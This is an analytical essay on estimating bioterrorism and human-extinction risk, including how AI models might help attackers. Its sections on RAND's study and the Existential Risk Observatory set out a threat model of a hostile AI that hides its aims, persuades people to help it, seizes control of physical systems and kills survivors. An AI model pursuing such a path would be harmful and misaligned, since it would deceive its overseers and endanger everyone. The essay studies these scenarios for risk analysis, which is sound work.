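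Smaller developers face the same problems with fewer resources. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the company Reflection, which compared how much its new model and an existing one, Kimi K3, helped novices with planning. The test included no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one outlier had a large influence. These limitations are better reasons to draw no conclusion. Comparing two models can show whether releasing the second increases the risk, but not whether both are harmless. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

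### Novices and organised groups

Most of the evidence above concerns novices, partly because they are easier to recruit for trials. METR's post stresses that the Active Site trial tested only one danger, and that trials with teams of experts working on new problems would be much harder to design and run. The lack of evidence about experts matters because skilled people account for much of the baseline risk. In Righetti's chain, a 1.32-fold improvement among the less qualified groups adds about 0.013 percentage points to the annual risk. The same improvement among biology PhDs would add three times as much, about 0.039 points.

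In an exercise published by Anthropic, six biologists with PhDs each worked in a team with an expert in using AI, and each team designed a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams with one, which Anthropic took as a sign that the AI model Mythos 5 had cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that the 16 hours of work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

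The time saved is striking, but the comparison between teams is weak. If all six teams were equally good, teams without a specialist would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so nobody knows whether the teams with specialists would have won without it. The exercise also ended with a written plan, and planning is the stage at which AI had looked most useful to novices before they entered a laboratory.

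Groups that are already fairly capable have less room to improve than novices. The rough calculation for organised groups used a 45% chance of technical success and gave an annual risk of about 0.2%. If AI raised that chance to 90%, the risk would only double, to about 0.4%. Novices with a 1% chance of success could in principle improve a hundredfold. But this comparison covers only how often known kinds of attack would succeed, and leaves out the more harmful attacks that an expert team might be able to carry out with AI.

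A terrorist group may not be able to use that help. Anthropic's "well-resourced" actors include governments, and when it discusses who might steal an unprotected copy of Mythos 5, it means a sophisticated state. An AI system could have helped Aum Shinrikyo's isolated scientists find some of their mistakes, but it couldn't have made Asahara listen to them. No test of a model measures how well a violent group would take advice.

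## From mass death to human extinction

Laboratory trials and knowledge tests help to show whether somebody could start a deadly epidemic. An estimate of extinction also requires a judgement about how likely that epidemic would be to kill everyone, and no test of an AI system measures this. Any pandemic that causes extinction must first become a catastrophe, so the probability splits into two parts:

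P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

Suppose two people agree that there is a 2% chance this century of an attack that kills at least a tenth of humanity. One thinks that one in 50 such attacks would end in extinction, and the other thinks one in 5,000. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from such an attack this century are then 0.04% and 0.0004%, even though they agree about terrorists, laboratories and AI.

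The conditional probability of extinction given a catastrophe, called the extinction share below, depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. A share that applies to pandemics killing 800 million people can't simply be multiplied by the 0.3% annual risk from the July 2025 survey, which covers epidemics that kill 100,000. Most of these epidemics would stop long before they threatened the species.

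### What the forecasts imply

An extinction share is a group's median forecast for extinction divided by its median forecast for catastrophe. The earlier figures of one in 80 and one in three are the shares for engineered pathogens from the 2022 tournament. The table adds the shares for other causes, calculated the same way from the forecasts up to 2100 that Williams and Hadshar report. A catastrophe again means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years.

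| Cause of the catastrophe | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | 1 in 80 | 1 in 3 |
| Natural pathogen | 1 in 560 | 1 in 85 |
| AI | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 54 | Not compared here |

The two groups' estimates of how often a catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens would end in extinction differ by a factor of about 27, far more than their estimates of how likely such a catastrophe is. For AI, the two groups nearly agreed on how often a catastrophe would end in extinction, but the AI experts thought a catastrophe 5.6 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

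A plausible reason for the agreement about AI is that a hostile AI could keep searching for survivors, which a disease cannot do. Expecting extinction from a pathogen requires believing that it would reach the last people anyway, or that something else would kill them.

These shares are rough because the two medians may come from different people and there were so few biorisk experts. But even after a large correction, the two groups would still differ widely on the extinction share.

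### The RAND study

In 2025, RAND published one of the few attempts to work out how a catastrophe could escalate to human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

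They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, not the collapse of society. They left aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could, through nuclear war, disease or climate change.

The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. It thought that a designed biological attack could probably kill almost everyone exposed, and that AI could help the attack reach most of the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. An AI trying to cause extinction would have to reach those people too, or kill them in some other way.

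The study identified four things that such an AI would need:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating after society had collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further action.

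Vermeer says the project would fail if any of the four conditions were missing. The list is about AI, but it also helps in thinking about terrorists. A few people might meet the first condition. The fourth would be much harder for them than for a machine that no longer needs humans, because they would depend on the same collapsing society as everyone else and might well catch the disease themselves.

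Vermeer's team did not estimate a probability. He notes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, and says his team doubted that such predictions were useful for making policy or reducing risk. That is reasonable for a study of what is possible, but it means that people on both sides can cite the result. The Sociable summarises the study as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, while Vermeer calls the task very hard but not completely out of the question. His description is consistent with an extinction share of either one in a hundred or one in a million.

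### How many people would be left

Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even a pandemic that deadly could fall far short of extinction.

| Share of humanity that dies | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
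| 99.99994% | About 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction |

The calculation assumes that the disease reaches everybody. If it never reaches a share u of the population, and kills a share m of the people it does reach, the number of survivors is

8 billion × [u + (1 − u)(1 − m)]

If the disease kills 99.99% of the people exposed to it (m) and 1% of people are never exposed (u), almost 81 million people survive, including the 80 million who were unexposed. Even if it killed everyone exposed, 5,000 people would survive as long as one person in 1.6 million escaped exposure. The deadlier the disease, the more human survival depends on people isolated enough to avoid it.

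According to Hadshar, some of the tournament's forecasters similarly argued that an AI would have little reason to spend the extensive resources needed to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places. Terrorists who wanted extinction would have a reason, but they would still need those resources.

How much protection isolation offers depends on whether isolated communities would fail independently or together. Suppose there are 100 communities that could survive on their own, each with only a 5% chance of escaping the disease. If their fates are independent, the chance that none escapes is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a single cause defeats all of them, such as a shared dependence on outside supplies. The chance that none escapes rises to about 10.5%, nearly all of it from the shared cause. These numbers are invented, but they suggest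 that a count of remote islands and villages is of little use without considering what could defeat all of them.

People would also change their behaviour. Many might not be convinced that they should stay at home if a disease killed one person in a thousand, but they would be if it killed most of the people who caught it. Curves that extrapolate from past death tolls to eight billion deaths leave out this reaction, which would probably become stronger as the disease came closer to causing extinction.

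Isolating to avoid infection makes extinction less likely, but it may make the collapse of civilisation more likely. *Extinction of the human species* describes a scenario from earlier research in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement badly enough to cause such a collapse. A power-station worker who stays at home, for example, is safer from infection, but everyone who relies on the power station is worse off.

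History gives the sceptics some support. The same review reports that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. The worst human example in the review is the Americas after European contact, where epidemics, along with war and conquest, killed 90% of the indigenous population by one estimate. A worldwide loss of 90% would still leave 160,000 times as many people as the tournament's threshold for extinction.

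None of these diseases was engineered, so they provide only limited evidence about one that is. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the review, knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. He is less dismissive of engineered pathogens, but says that robust probabilities are impossible. He thinks disease is most plausible as one of several causes of extinction.

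### Terrorists who want everyone dead

Most terrorists want something from other people, such as territory or a change in the law, which they could not get if everyone were dead. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) examine the exceptions in *Existential Terrorism*. They define existential terrorism as action by any non-state group or individual that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whether or not that is the aim.

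They think it is almost certain that at least a handful of the eight billion people alive would like to exterminate humanity. But an individual would find this much harder to do than a group would, and the members of a group would all have to share the aim. A bad childhood or a mental illness might explain one person's wish to end the world, but a group would normally need an ideology.

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that might lead terrorists to seek human extinction. Some apocalyptic believers think they must destroy a corrupt world to bring about a better one. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. The third ideology is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, a moral theory that prioritizes reducing suffering. Someone who held it could conclude that ending all human life would be a kindness, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of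 no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

Several of the best-known groups and individuals cited as examples did not want to kill every human. R.I.S.E. planned to repopulate the Earth with its own members. Ted Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial civilisation, which would count as an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovered. Even Aum Shinrikyo's aim is disputed. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe an attempt to start an apocalyptic war, while *Extinction of the human species* says the cult meant to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. A group that plans to survive its attack has to protect some people from its own weapon, and humanity survives if that protection works.

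Even a group that did want total extinction would need enormous resources. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that terrorists could even plausibly make and use themselves on that scale, because pathogens reproduce and spread. The attack would also have to keep killing after governments and doctors had responded. In their shorter article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, they say this would probably take "historically unique" levels of technology, organisation and money. Experts disagree about how long the technical obstacles will last, and Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that terrorists might overcome them in the not-too-distant future.

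They also describe indirect routes. Terrorists might provoke a nuclear war between states, or sabotage a measure that protects humanity from some other danger. They might also do existential harm by accident. For example, a limited biological attack could lead governments to restrict research so severely that scientists can't respond to a much worse pandemic later. An estimate that multiplies the probabilities of the stages of a direct attack would leave this out, along with the opposite possibility, that a limited attack frightens governments into building better defences.

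Deliberately provoking a nuclear war would take great expertise, as a direct attack would. Sabotage and accidental harm may need only modest abilities, but they depend far more on circumstances. One example in the Irregular Warfare Initiative article is a bomb that delays a mission to deflect an asteroid. Many terrorists could build a bomb, but the delay would matter only if a large asteroid were about to hit the Earth. *Extinction of the human species* puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre wide at 1 in 120,000 over the coming century, so this route to extinction can't be more likely than that.

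Kallenborn and Ackerman preliminarily conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They give no probability. Their analysis is more useful for identifying what would have to be true for terrorists to cause such harm than for choosing between one in ten thousand and one in ten million. It does give a reason to reject the experts' one in three for terrorist attacks, because most attackers capable of causing a catastrophe would not be trying to kill everyone. But the tournament's question also covered states and accidents, so one in three was not necessarily the experts' estimate for terrorists.

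### Fodor's five conditions

James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, estimated the probability of each condition needed for an engineered pandemic to cause human extinction within a century. Each estimate assumes that the conditions listed above it hold.

| Condition | Fodor's estimate |
|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing human extinction is possible at all | 1% |
| Technology makes it feasible within a century | 10% |
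| Some person or organisation produces and releases it | 20% |
| The public-health response fails in every major country | 10% |
| Vaccines, treatments and other medical responses come too late | 10% |
| All five | 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000 |

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 17,000 times higher than Fodor's. Fodor says his own figures should not be taken very seriously, and offers them mainly to show where he disagrees with Ord and by how much.

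Fodor's lowest figure is for whether such a pathogen is possible. He takes about 7,000 people as the smallest population that could survive in the long run, so more than 99.9999% of humanity would have to die. He also argues that changing one feature of an organism tends to affect others, which makes it hard to combine everything that extinction would require. The RAND team was less sure that this difficulty would prevent extinction, because it thought a designed attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. A reader persuaded by RAND who raised Fodor's lowest figure to 50% and kept his others would get 1 in 10,000.

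The result also depends on how Fodor turned words into numbers. He judged the first condition "very unlikely" (1%) and three others "unlikely" (10% each). If he had kept the same verbal judgements but used 5% for "very unlikely", 30% for "unlikely" and 40% instead of 20% for the release, the product would be about 1 in 1,900, or 270 times his result.

The failures of the last two defences are probably related as well. A pathogen that defeated public-health measures in every major country would have done so quickly or in some unexpected way, and either would make it harder to develop a vaccine in time. Each figure in Fodor's table assumes that the previous conditions hold, so the table could account for this, but he says he treated the conditions as roughly independent. If the chance of medical failure were 50% once public-health measures had failed, the result would be 1 in 100,000.

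His reasoning about public health, by contrast, suggests a lower risk of extinction, because he says a successful response in just one country would probably be enough to prevent it. If ten countries each had an independent 80% chance of failing, all ten would fail about 11% of the time, which is close to his estimate of 10%. His estimate therefore already assumes either that most countries would be likely to fail or that they would tend to fail together.

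One reader correctly replied that Fodor was estimating extinction, while Ord was estimating the wider category of existential catastrophe. The reader doubted that this explained much of the difference, because Ord seemed fairly optimistic about recovery from a collapse. The arithmetic supports that doubt, since unrecoverable collapses would have to be about 17,000 times as likely as extinction for the definitions alone to explain the gap.

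### Collapse without recovery

A person can still accept that extinction is very unlikely and worry about a permanent collapse. That requires adding a second way for a catastrophe to become existential:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × [P(extinction given catastrophe) + P(permanent collapse given catastrophe)]

Counting permanent collapse as well as extinction matters most for people who estimate a low extinction share. Suppose that one catastrophe in 20 led to permanent collapse. The total risk would be five times the extinction risk with the superforecasters' extinction share of one in 80, but only 15% higher than the extinction risk with the experts' share of one in three.

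The population itself could probably recover. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, there would be eight billion people again in about 930 years. At 0.1% a year it would take about 9,200 years, which is still short compared with the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed.

Civilisation might not recover so easily. Survivors would have libraries, tools and domesticated crops, but they might lack the specialists to use them, and earlier generations have already taken much of the most accessible fuel and ore. Fodor thinks famine is unlikely to kill all the survivors, because more deaths would leave more stored food for each of them. That holds for the first months or years, but after that survivors would have to grow more food.

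Past plagues are only a loose test of whether humanity would survive a global catastrophe, because survivors of a regional disaster could get help, trade and knowledge from outside the region. *Extinction of the human species* cites a related warning by the researcher Seth Baum that humanity's long record of surviving natural dangers does not account for the fragility of modern civilisation. Early humans, for example, did not depend on an electricity grid. But there were far fewer of them and they knew much less about disease, so it isn't clear that modern societies are more likely to fail permanently.

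A permanent collapse that began with a terrorist attack would still be the work of human terrorists, so including it could raise an estimate of existential catastrophe from terrorism, but not an estimate of extinction. Including such collapses also does not easily justify Ord's figure of 1 in 30. The biorisk experts' 3% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is equivalent to about 3.8% over a century if the rate stays constant, so nearly nine in ten of those catastrophes would have to be existential to reach Ord's figure.

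### Several attacks at once

Another objection is that estimates of survival usually consider one disease, while attackers might release several. The RAND team judged that lethality could approach 100% with a combination of diseases. *Extinction of the human species* describes one or more pathogens acting together with other factors as more plausible than a single disease acting alone.

Multiplying survival rates exaggerates the combined effect of several diseases, though, because survival is not random. If three diseases each spared a random 10% of people, independently, only 0.1% of humanity, or eight million people, would survive all three. But a community that has isolated itself from one disease has probably isolated itself from the others too, so if 1% of humanity did this, about 80 million people would survive however many diseases there were.

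Other disasters could add to a pandemic's death toll, and they would not have to spread the way the disease does. Fodor considers a full-scale nuclear war after a pandemic the most devastating possibility, but he sees no clear reason why one would follow and thinks such a pandemic would leave countries much less able to fight. That may be true of long wars, but a frightened government with nuclear weapons would need very few healthy people to start a short nuclear war.

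Several coordinated releases would be terrorism by humans, but probably not by a lone actor. They would take more people, money and secrecy than a single attack, so anyone who raises the extinction share to allow for them should also lower the estimate of how many attackers could carry them out. If states then went to war, the terrorists would have started the catastrophe but would be only partly responsible for its final size.

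### AI as more than a tool

The scenarios so far have mostly involved a human attacker using AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a sufficiently advanced AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, so it would not need to kill everyone at once.

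The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which led the Netherlands to surrender after killing 1,150 people, only about 0.01% of its population of nine million. The same proportion of humanity today would be about a million people, far below the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, which was a tenth of humanity. If the Observatory is right, the event that decides whether humanity survives might not look like a catastrophe at the time.

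The comparison shows that seizing control can take far fewer deaths than extermination. It doesn't show that an AI could seize control, since the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. A commenter on the article also complained that it gave no concrete example of how an AI could succeed, and pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction directly. Both complaints seem fair. The Observatory describes a real gap in RAND's study, but it hasn't shown how likely an AI is to seize control.

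If an AI chose extinction and acted alone, the case would belong in an estimate of humanity losing control of AI, not of terrorism by humans, even if the AI used a disease. If terrorists deliberately released or directed such a system, they would be responsible for the attack, and Kallenborn and Ackerman would count it as existential terrorism. The terrorists would supply the goal, which is the first of RAND's four requirements, and rely on the AI for most of the rest. The probability would then depend mainly on whether anyone had built such a system and whether terrorists could get hold of it, and much less on how many people can work in a biology laboratory. Adding an estimate for bioterrorism to one for loss of control would count this case twice if both included it.

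## How far the numbers can be trusted and used

Every estimate of this risk depends on at least one quantity that nobody has measured, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic if they could. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore these estimates. Others accept the use of numbers but object to treating terrorists as hazards that, like earthquakes, don't respond to countermeasures.

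### Whether governments should act on the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is a reference class, such as the past accidents that insurers use to price car insurance. Another is a reliable theory. Scientists can use physics and thousands of small impacts to estimate how rarely a large asteroid hits the Earth, even though nobody has observed it happen. Without either of these, the forecaster can point to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor find none of the three for human extinction caused by AI.

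For a less extreme case, a terrorist epidemic that kills 10,000 people, Righetti could estimate the death toll from natural epidemics and the number of trained biologists from university statistics, but he had no comparable data on the number of would-be attackers. There is hardly any more evidence about human extinction by an engineered disease than about extinction by AI, so the objection is much stronger against Ord's 1 in 30 than against a figure for a smaller epidemic.

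A good record on everyday questions is little evidence of how well someone judges rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer, but there are not many comparable threats to forecast.

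The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent an event causing $10 trillion of harm. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive acts as if the annual chance of the event were below 1 in 10,000. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes an analysis that calls weighing the costs and benefits of defence "a meaningless exercise" without some estimate of how likely an attack is.

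The same analysis cites a survey in which 62% of security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years between 10% and 50%. The top of that range would justify five times as much spending as the bottom. So the reply shows that a government can't avoid the question of probability, but it doesn't show that the published estimates are good enough to set a budget.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes an explanation to the people its policies burden, such as those who would lose access to open AI models, and that a guess doesn't count as one. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, or to companies using them. Their demand is reasonable for a very restrictive ban, but less persuasive against precautions that burden people little. People whom a released model might endanger also deserve an explanation.

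They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Some policies meet both conditions. For example, faster vaccine production would help against natural pandemics even if no terrorist ever tried to start one.

Another reader pointed out that a probability means little without stated assumptions about what people will do about the danger. If we were certain to deflect any approaching asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme would raise it. Righetti avoids this problem by stating that his figures for AI assume no new safeguards. Forecasters who are asked only what will happen in 2028 will take into account whatever precautions they expect. If a government abandoned those precautions because the forecast was low, the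 forecast would no longer apply.

### Attackers who respond

Terrorists can also respond to an estimate, or to the defences based on it. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that ranked 28 disease agents by risk. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for each choice a terrorist might make, and computer models estimated the consequences. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review DHS had requested, found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support.

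The main objection was that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as they would to an earthquake or a reactor failure, as five members of the review committee explain in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagine the same method applied to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

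The example is a little unfair to the method, because an assessment that adds up all the scenarios can give a large total even though each one looks unlikely in advance. The better argument against the method is that terrorists choose their attacks after looking for weaknesses, so their choices depend on the defences that the assessment is supposed to guide.

DHS seems to have disputed some of the criticism, since its response includes an attachment named "AllegedMathematicalErrors". DHS said on its website that it would adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable", which let it decide which recommendations qualified.

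Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give examples of risk estimates that change attackers' behaviour. Suppose experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads it might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting failure. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the published ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might instead copy the attack ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

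Keeping the assessment secret doesn't remove the difficulty. In another of their examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance, and without defences a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either prepare heavily for B, cutting deaths from a successful B to 100,000, or prepare lightly for both, cutting deaths from a success with either to 200,000. On a conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should prepare only for B. But the attacker may learn more before choosing. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from their numbers.

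| What the attacker learns before choosing | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work, choosing A if both would | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Preparing only for B is better if the attacker learns nothing, and worse in the other two cases. A defender who doesn't know which case applies can compare the worst outcomes, which are 342,000 deaths when preparing only for B and 144,000 when preparing lightly for both, and choose the lower one. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust decision, which requires a list of possible situations but not their probabilities. But the answer depends on the list, and a defender who includes every far-fetched possibility may spend a great deal of money preparing for the worst one.

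The review committee proposed models that calculate which action would best serve the terrorists' aims, instead of asking experts how likely each action is. These would probably be an improvement for a group like al-Qaeda, but they can make terrorists look too rational. Aum Shinrikyo spent time on an earthquake machine, which no sensible model of its interests would have predicted. In a later reply to other risk analysts, Brown and Cox themselves warn that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things that the analysts don't. (Brown sat on the review committee, so the two critiques are not independent.)

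This objection weakens rankings of particular attacks more than it weakens estimates of the overall annual probability, which may hardly change if an attacker switches from one disease to another. It is also a bigger problem for estimates of how much safeguards reduce the risk. The median expert in the July 2025 survey thought a package of safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, but the true reduction would be smaller if attackers adapted in ways the experts had not considered.

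### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

DHS originally classified its assessment as secret. The review committee could study the details, but DHS declassified only parts of the assessment for publication. The committee had to write its interim report before it received the assessment. The National Academies say the committee relied on briefings from DHS and other organisations.

As with Ord's argument, readers of estimates of AI-assisted terrorism can't judge evidence they haven't seen. For good reasons, governments keep information about foiled plots secret, AI companies don't publish everything their testers find, and researchers leave out details that could help an attacker.

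The secret evidence could justify a higher estimate if it includes serious plots that the public has not heard about, or a lower one if it includes many hopeless plots, which would suggest that the task is harder than it looks. Secret evidence can also be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that did not exist.

A partial solution is to let independent reviewers see the evidence and publish a judgement of its quality. The 2008 review did this and found uncorrected mistakes in a secret document meant to guide national spending. Another partial solution is to publish the broad inputs without the technical details behind them, as Righetti did with his rate of attempts.

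### Very small probabilities

Even with all the evidence available, people would find it hard to express their beliefs as very small numbers. The most dramatic sign of this is the experiment in which answers changed by six orders of magnitude between percentages and odds. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower.

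Without training, people tend to group all small probabilities together as "very unlikely". Annual chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 may feel much the same, but for an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people, the first means 2,500 expected deaths a year and the second means 25. A survey could reveal this problem by asking half of its participants for percentages and the other half for odds. If the two halves gave answers a hundred times apart, that difference should be reported as part of the uncertainty.

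Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic rule does push answers above the forecaster's median, but it doesn't make them too high. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns no chance to an event that then happens, and almost no penalty for overstating a tiny risk. Someone unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% therefore has a reason to answer near the top of the range. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note, the rule rewards giving the mean of one's range. If 0.01% and 1% are equally likely, the mean is about 0.5%, which is the correct probability for someone that unsure.

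### When experts agree

Experts have usually read the same papers, and often one another's estimates, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had reached their answers separately. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who worry about a danger are more likely to study it, and that a published median anchors the answers to the next survey. Their examples concern AI, but the same problems may apply to biosecurity, which is also a small field.

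The effect of shared errors can be calculated. If n people's errors have an average correlation of r with one another, the mean of their answers is as accurate as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent answers of the same quality. With 46 experts, the number in the July 2025 survey, and an invented correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 3.2. A thousand such experts would be worth only 3.3. A much larger panel of similar people would therefore add almost nothing, but a few people with different training and sources might add a lot.

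*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), which asked about threats from weapons of mass destruction, shows how selective a distinguished panel can be. Richard Lugar, a US senator who had helped create a programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, sent questions to 132 specialists whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. Almost four-fifths of the respondents thought their country spent too little on stopping the spread of such weapons, and none thought it spent too much. Lugar had tried to include people from the left and the right, and said that the survey was not a scientific poll. But a panel in which nobody favours less spending probably includes few people who think the danger is exaggerated. The survey also excluded serving US administration officials, who had the best access to secret evidence.

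### How earlier forecasts turned out

Lugar asked about attacks anywhere in the world, by governments or terrorists. The analysis that the Johns Hopkins laboratory quotes wrongly describes them as attacks on the United States. The average estimates for the next ten years were 29.2% for a nuclear attack, 32.6% for a biological one, and 40% for a radiological one, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The median was 20% for both nuclear and biological attacks.

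By 2015, there had been no nuclear attack and no major radiological one. The list of bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, which runs to 2014, includes no deaths after the anthrax letters of 2001. This is mild evidence against the experts' estimates. If their average estimates were right and the three risks were independent, there was a 29% chance that none of these attacks would happen. A sceptic who gave each attack a 2% chance would have put that probability at 94%, so the outcome favours the sceptic over the experts by a little more than three to one.

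The average estimate for a chemical attack within ten years was 30.5%, and a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013. Lugar also suggested that the chance of an attack with any weapon of mass destruction was as high as 70% over ten years. If the Damascus attack counts, such an attack did happen, though probably not in the way most readers had imagined.

The average five-year estimate for a nuclear attack was 16.4%, so even if that was exactly right, five years without one were by far the most likely outcome. Arms Control Wonk (2009) made a common mistake when it remarked, after four years, that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid. The experts also disagreed widely. Of the 82 who answered that question, nine put the chance at 50% or more and six put it at or near zero. Five years without a nuclear attack favour an estimate of zero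 over one of 50% by only two to one.

Some official warnings were impossible to score. *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says* (Kellerhals, 2008) reports that a commission set up by the US Congress concluded that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency. No terrorist attack with such a weapon caused mass deaths in those years, but the commission's defenders can say that the world did act, and nobody knows how much action would have been enough.

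Leitenberg (2009) quotes a stronger claim from 2005 by Senator William Frist, who called biological weapons the greatest existential threat in the world and said an attack within ten years was "inevitable". His prediction was almost certain to come true if any incident counts, since there had been about one a year, including hoaxes, but it was wrong if he meant an attack on the scale that "existential" suggests. Recent surveys are less ambiguous because they state a death toll and a date.

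In a more systematic test, the Forecasting Research Institute later checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the short-range questions. Yet the biorisk experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by an engineered pathogen was 100 times the superforecasters'. At the group level, short-range accuracy was therefore not associated with higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2024 that anyone who trusts such forecasts at all should trust the superforecasters more, because earlier research had found them more accurate than specialists. The tournament's results so far don't support that preference.

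### What ten quiet years can show

Ten years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence than the 50 considered earlier. Suppose the annual chance of a biological catastrophe is either 1% or 0.1%. The chance of ten years without one is 90.4% at the higher rate and 99.0% at the lower. Ten such years therefore reduce the odds in favour of the higher rate by only about 9%, and an observer who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now favour the lower one by about 52 to 48.

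A catastrophe in those ten years would be far more informative. Its probability is 9.6% at the higher rate and 1.0% at the lower, so it would shift the odds almost tenfold towards the higher rate. The public may therefore think for long periods that the people who worried were wrong, even though each quiet year provides almost no evidence of that.

More frequent events can test parts of an estimate much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones, because people can check the answers within a few years. The laboratory trial with novices has already shown that most forecasters expected too much success. Counting attempts would be another good test. The rates in Righetti's model imply about 26 serious attempts a decade worldwide, while the recorded rate of attempts to obtain biological agents implies about four. If every attempt became public, a ten-year count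 would easily show which figure is closer. Many attempts may stay secret, so government agencies could run this test better than outsiders can.

### Comparing risks and choosing what to study

Rough figures can still be useful for comparing dangers if the same people estimate every danger in the same way. The median respondent in the 2005 survey thought a radiological attack twice as likely over ten years as a nuclear or biological one. That comparison could be right even if all the figures were several times too high. Radiological attacks may not deserve the most money, though, because a contagious disease could kill far more people. Comparisons are also less reliable when different people make them. Ord considers engineered pandemics much more dangerous than nuclear war, and the superforecasters think the opposite.

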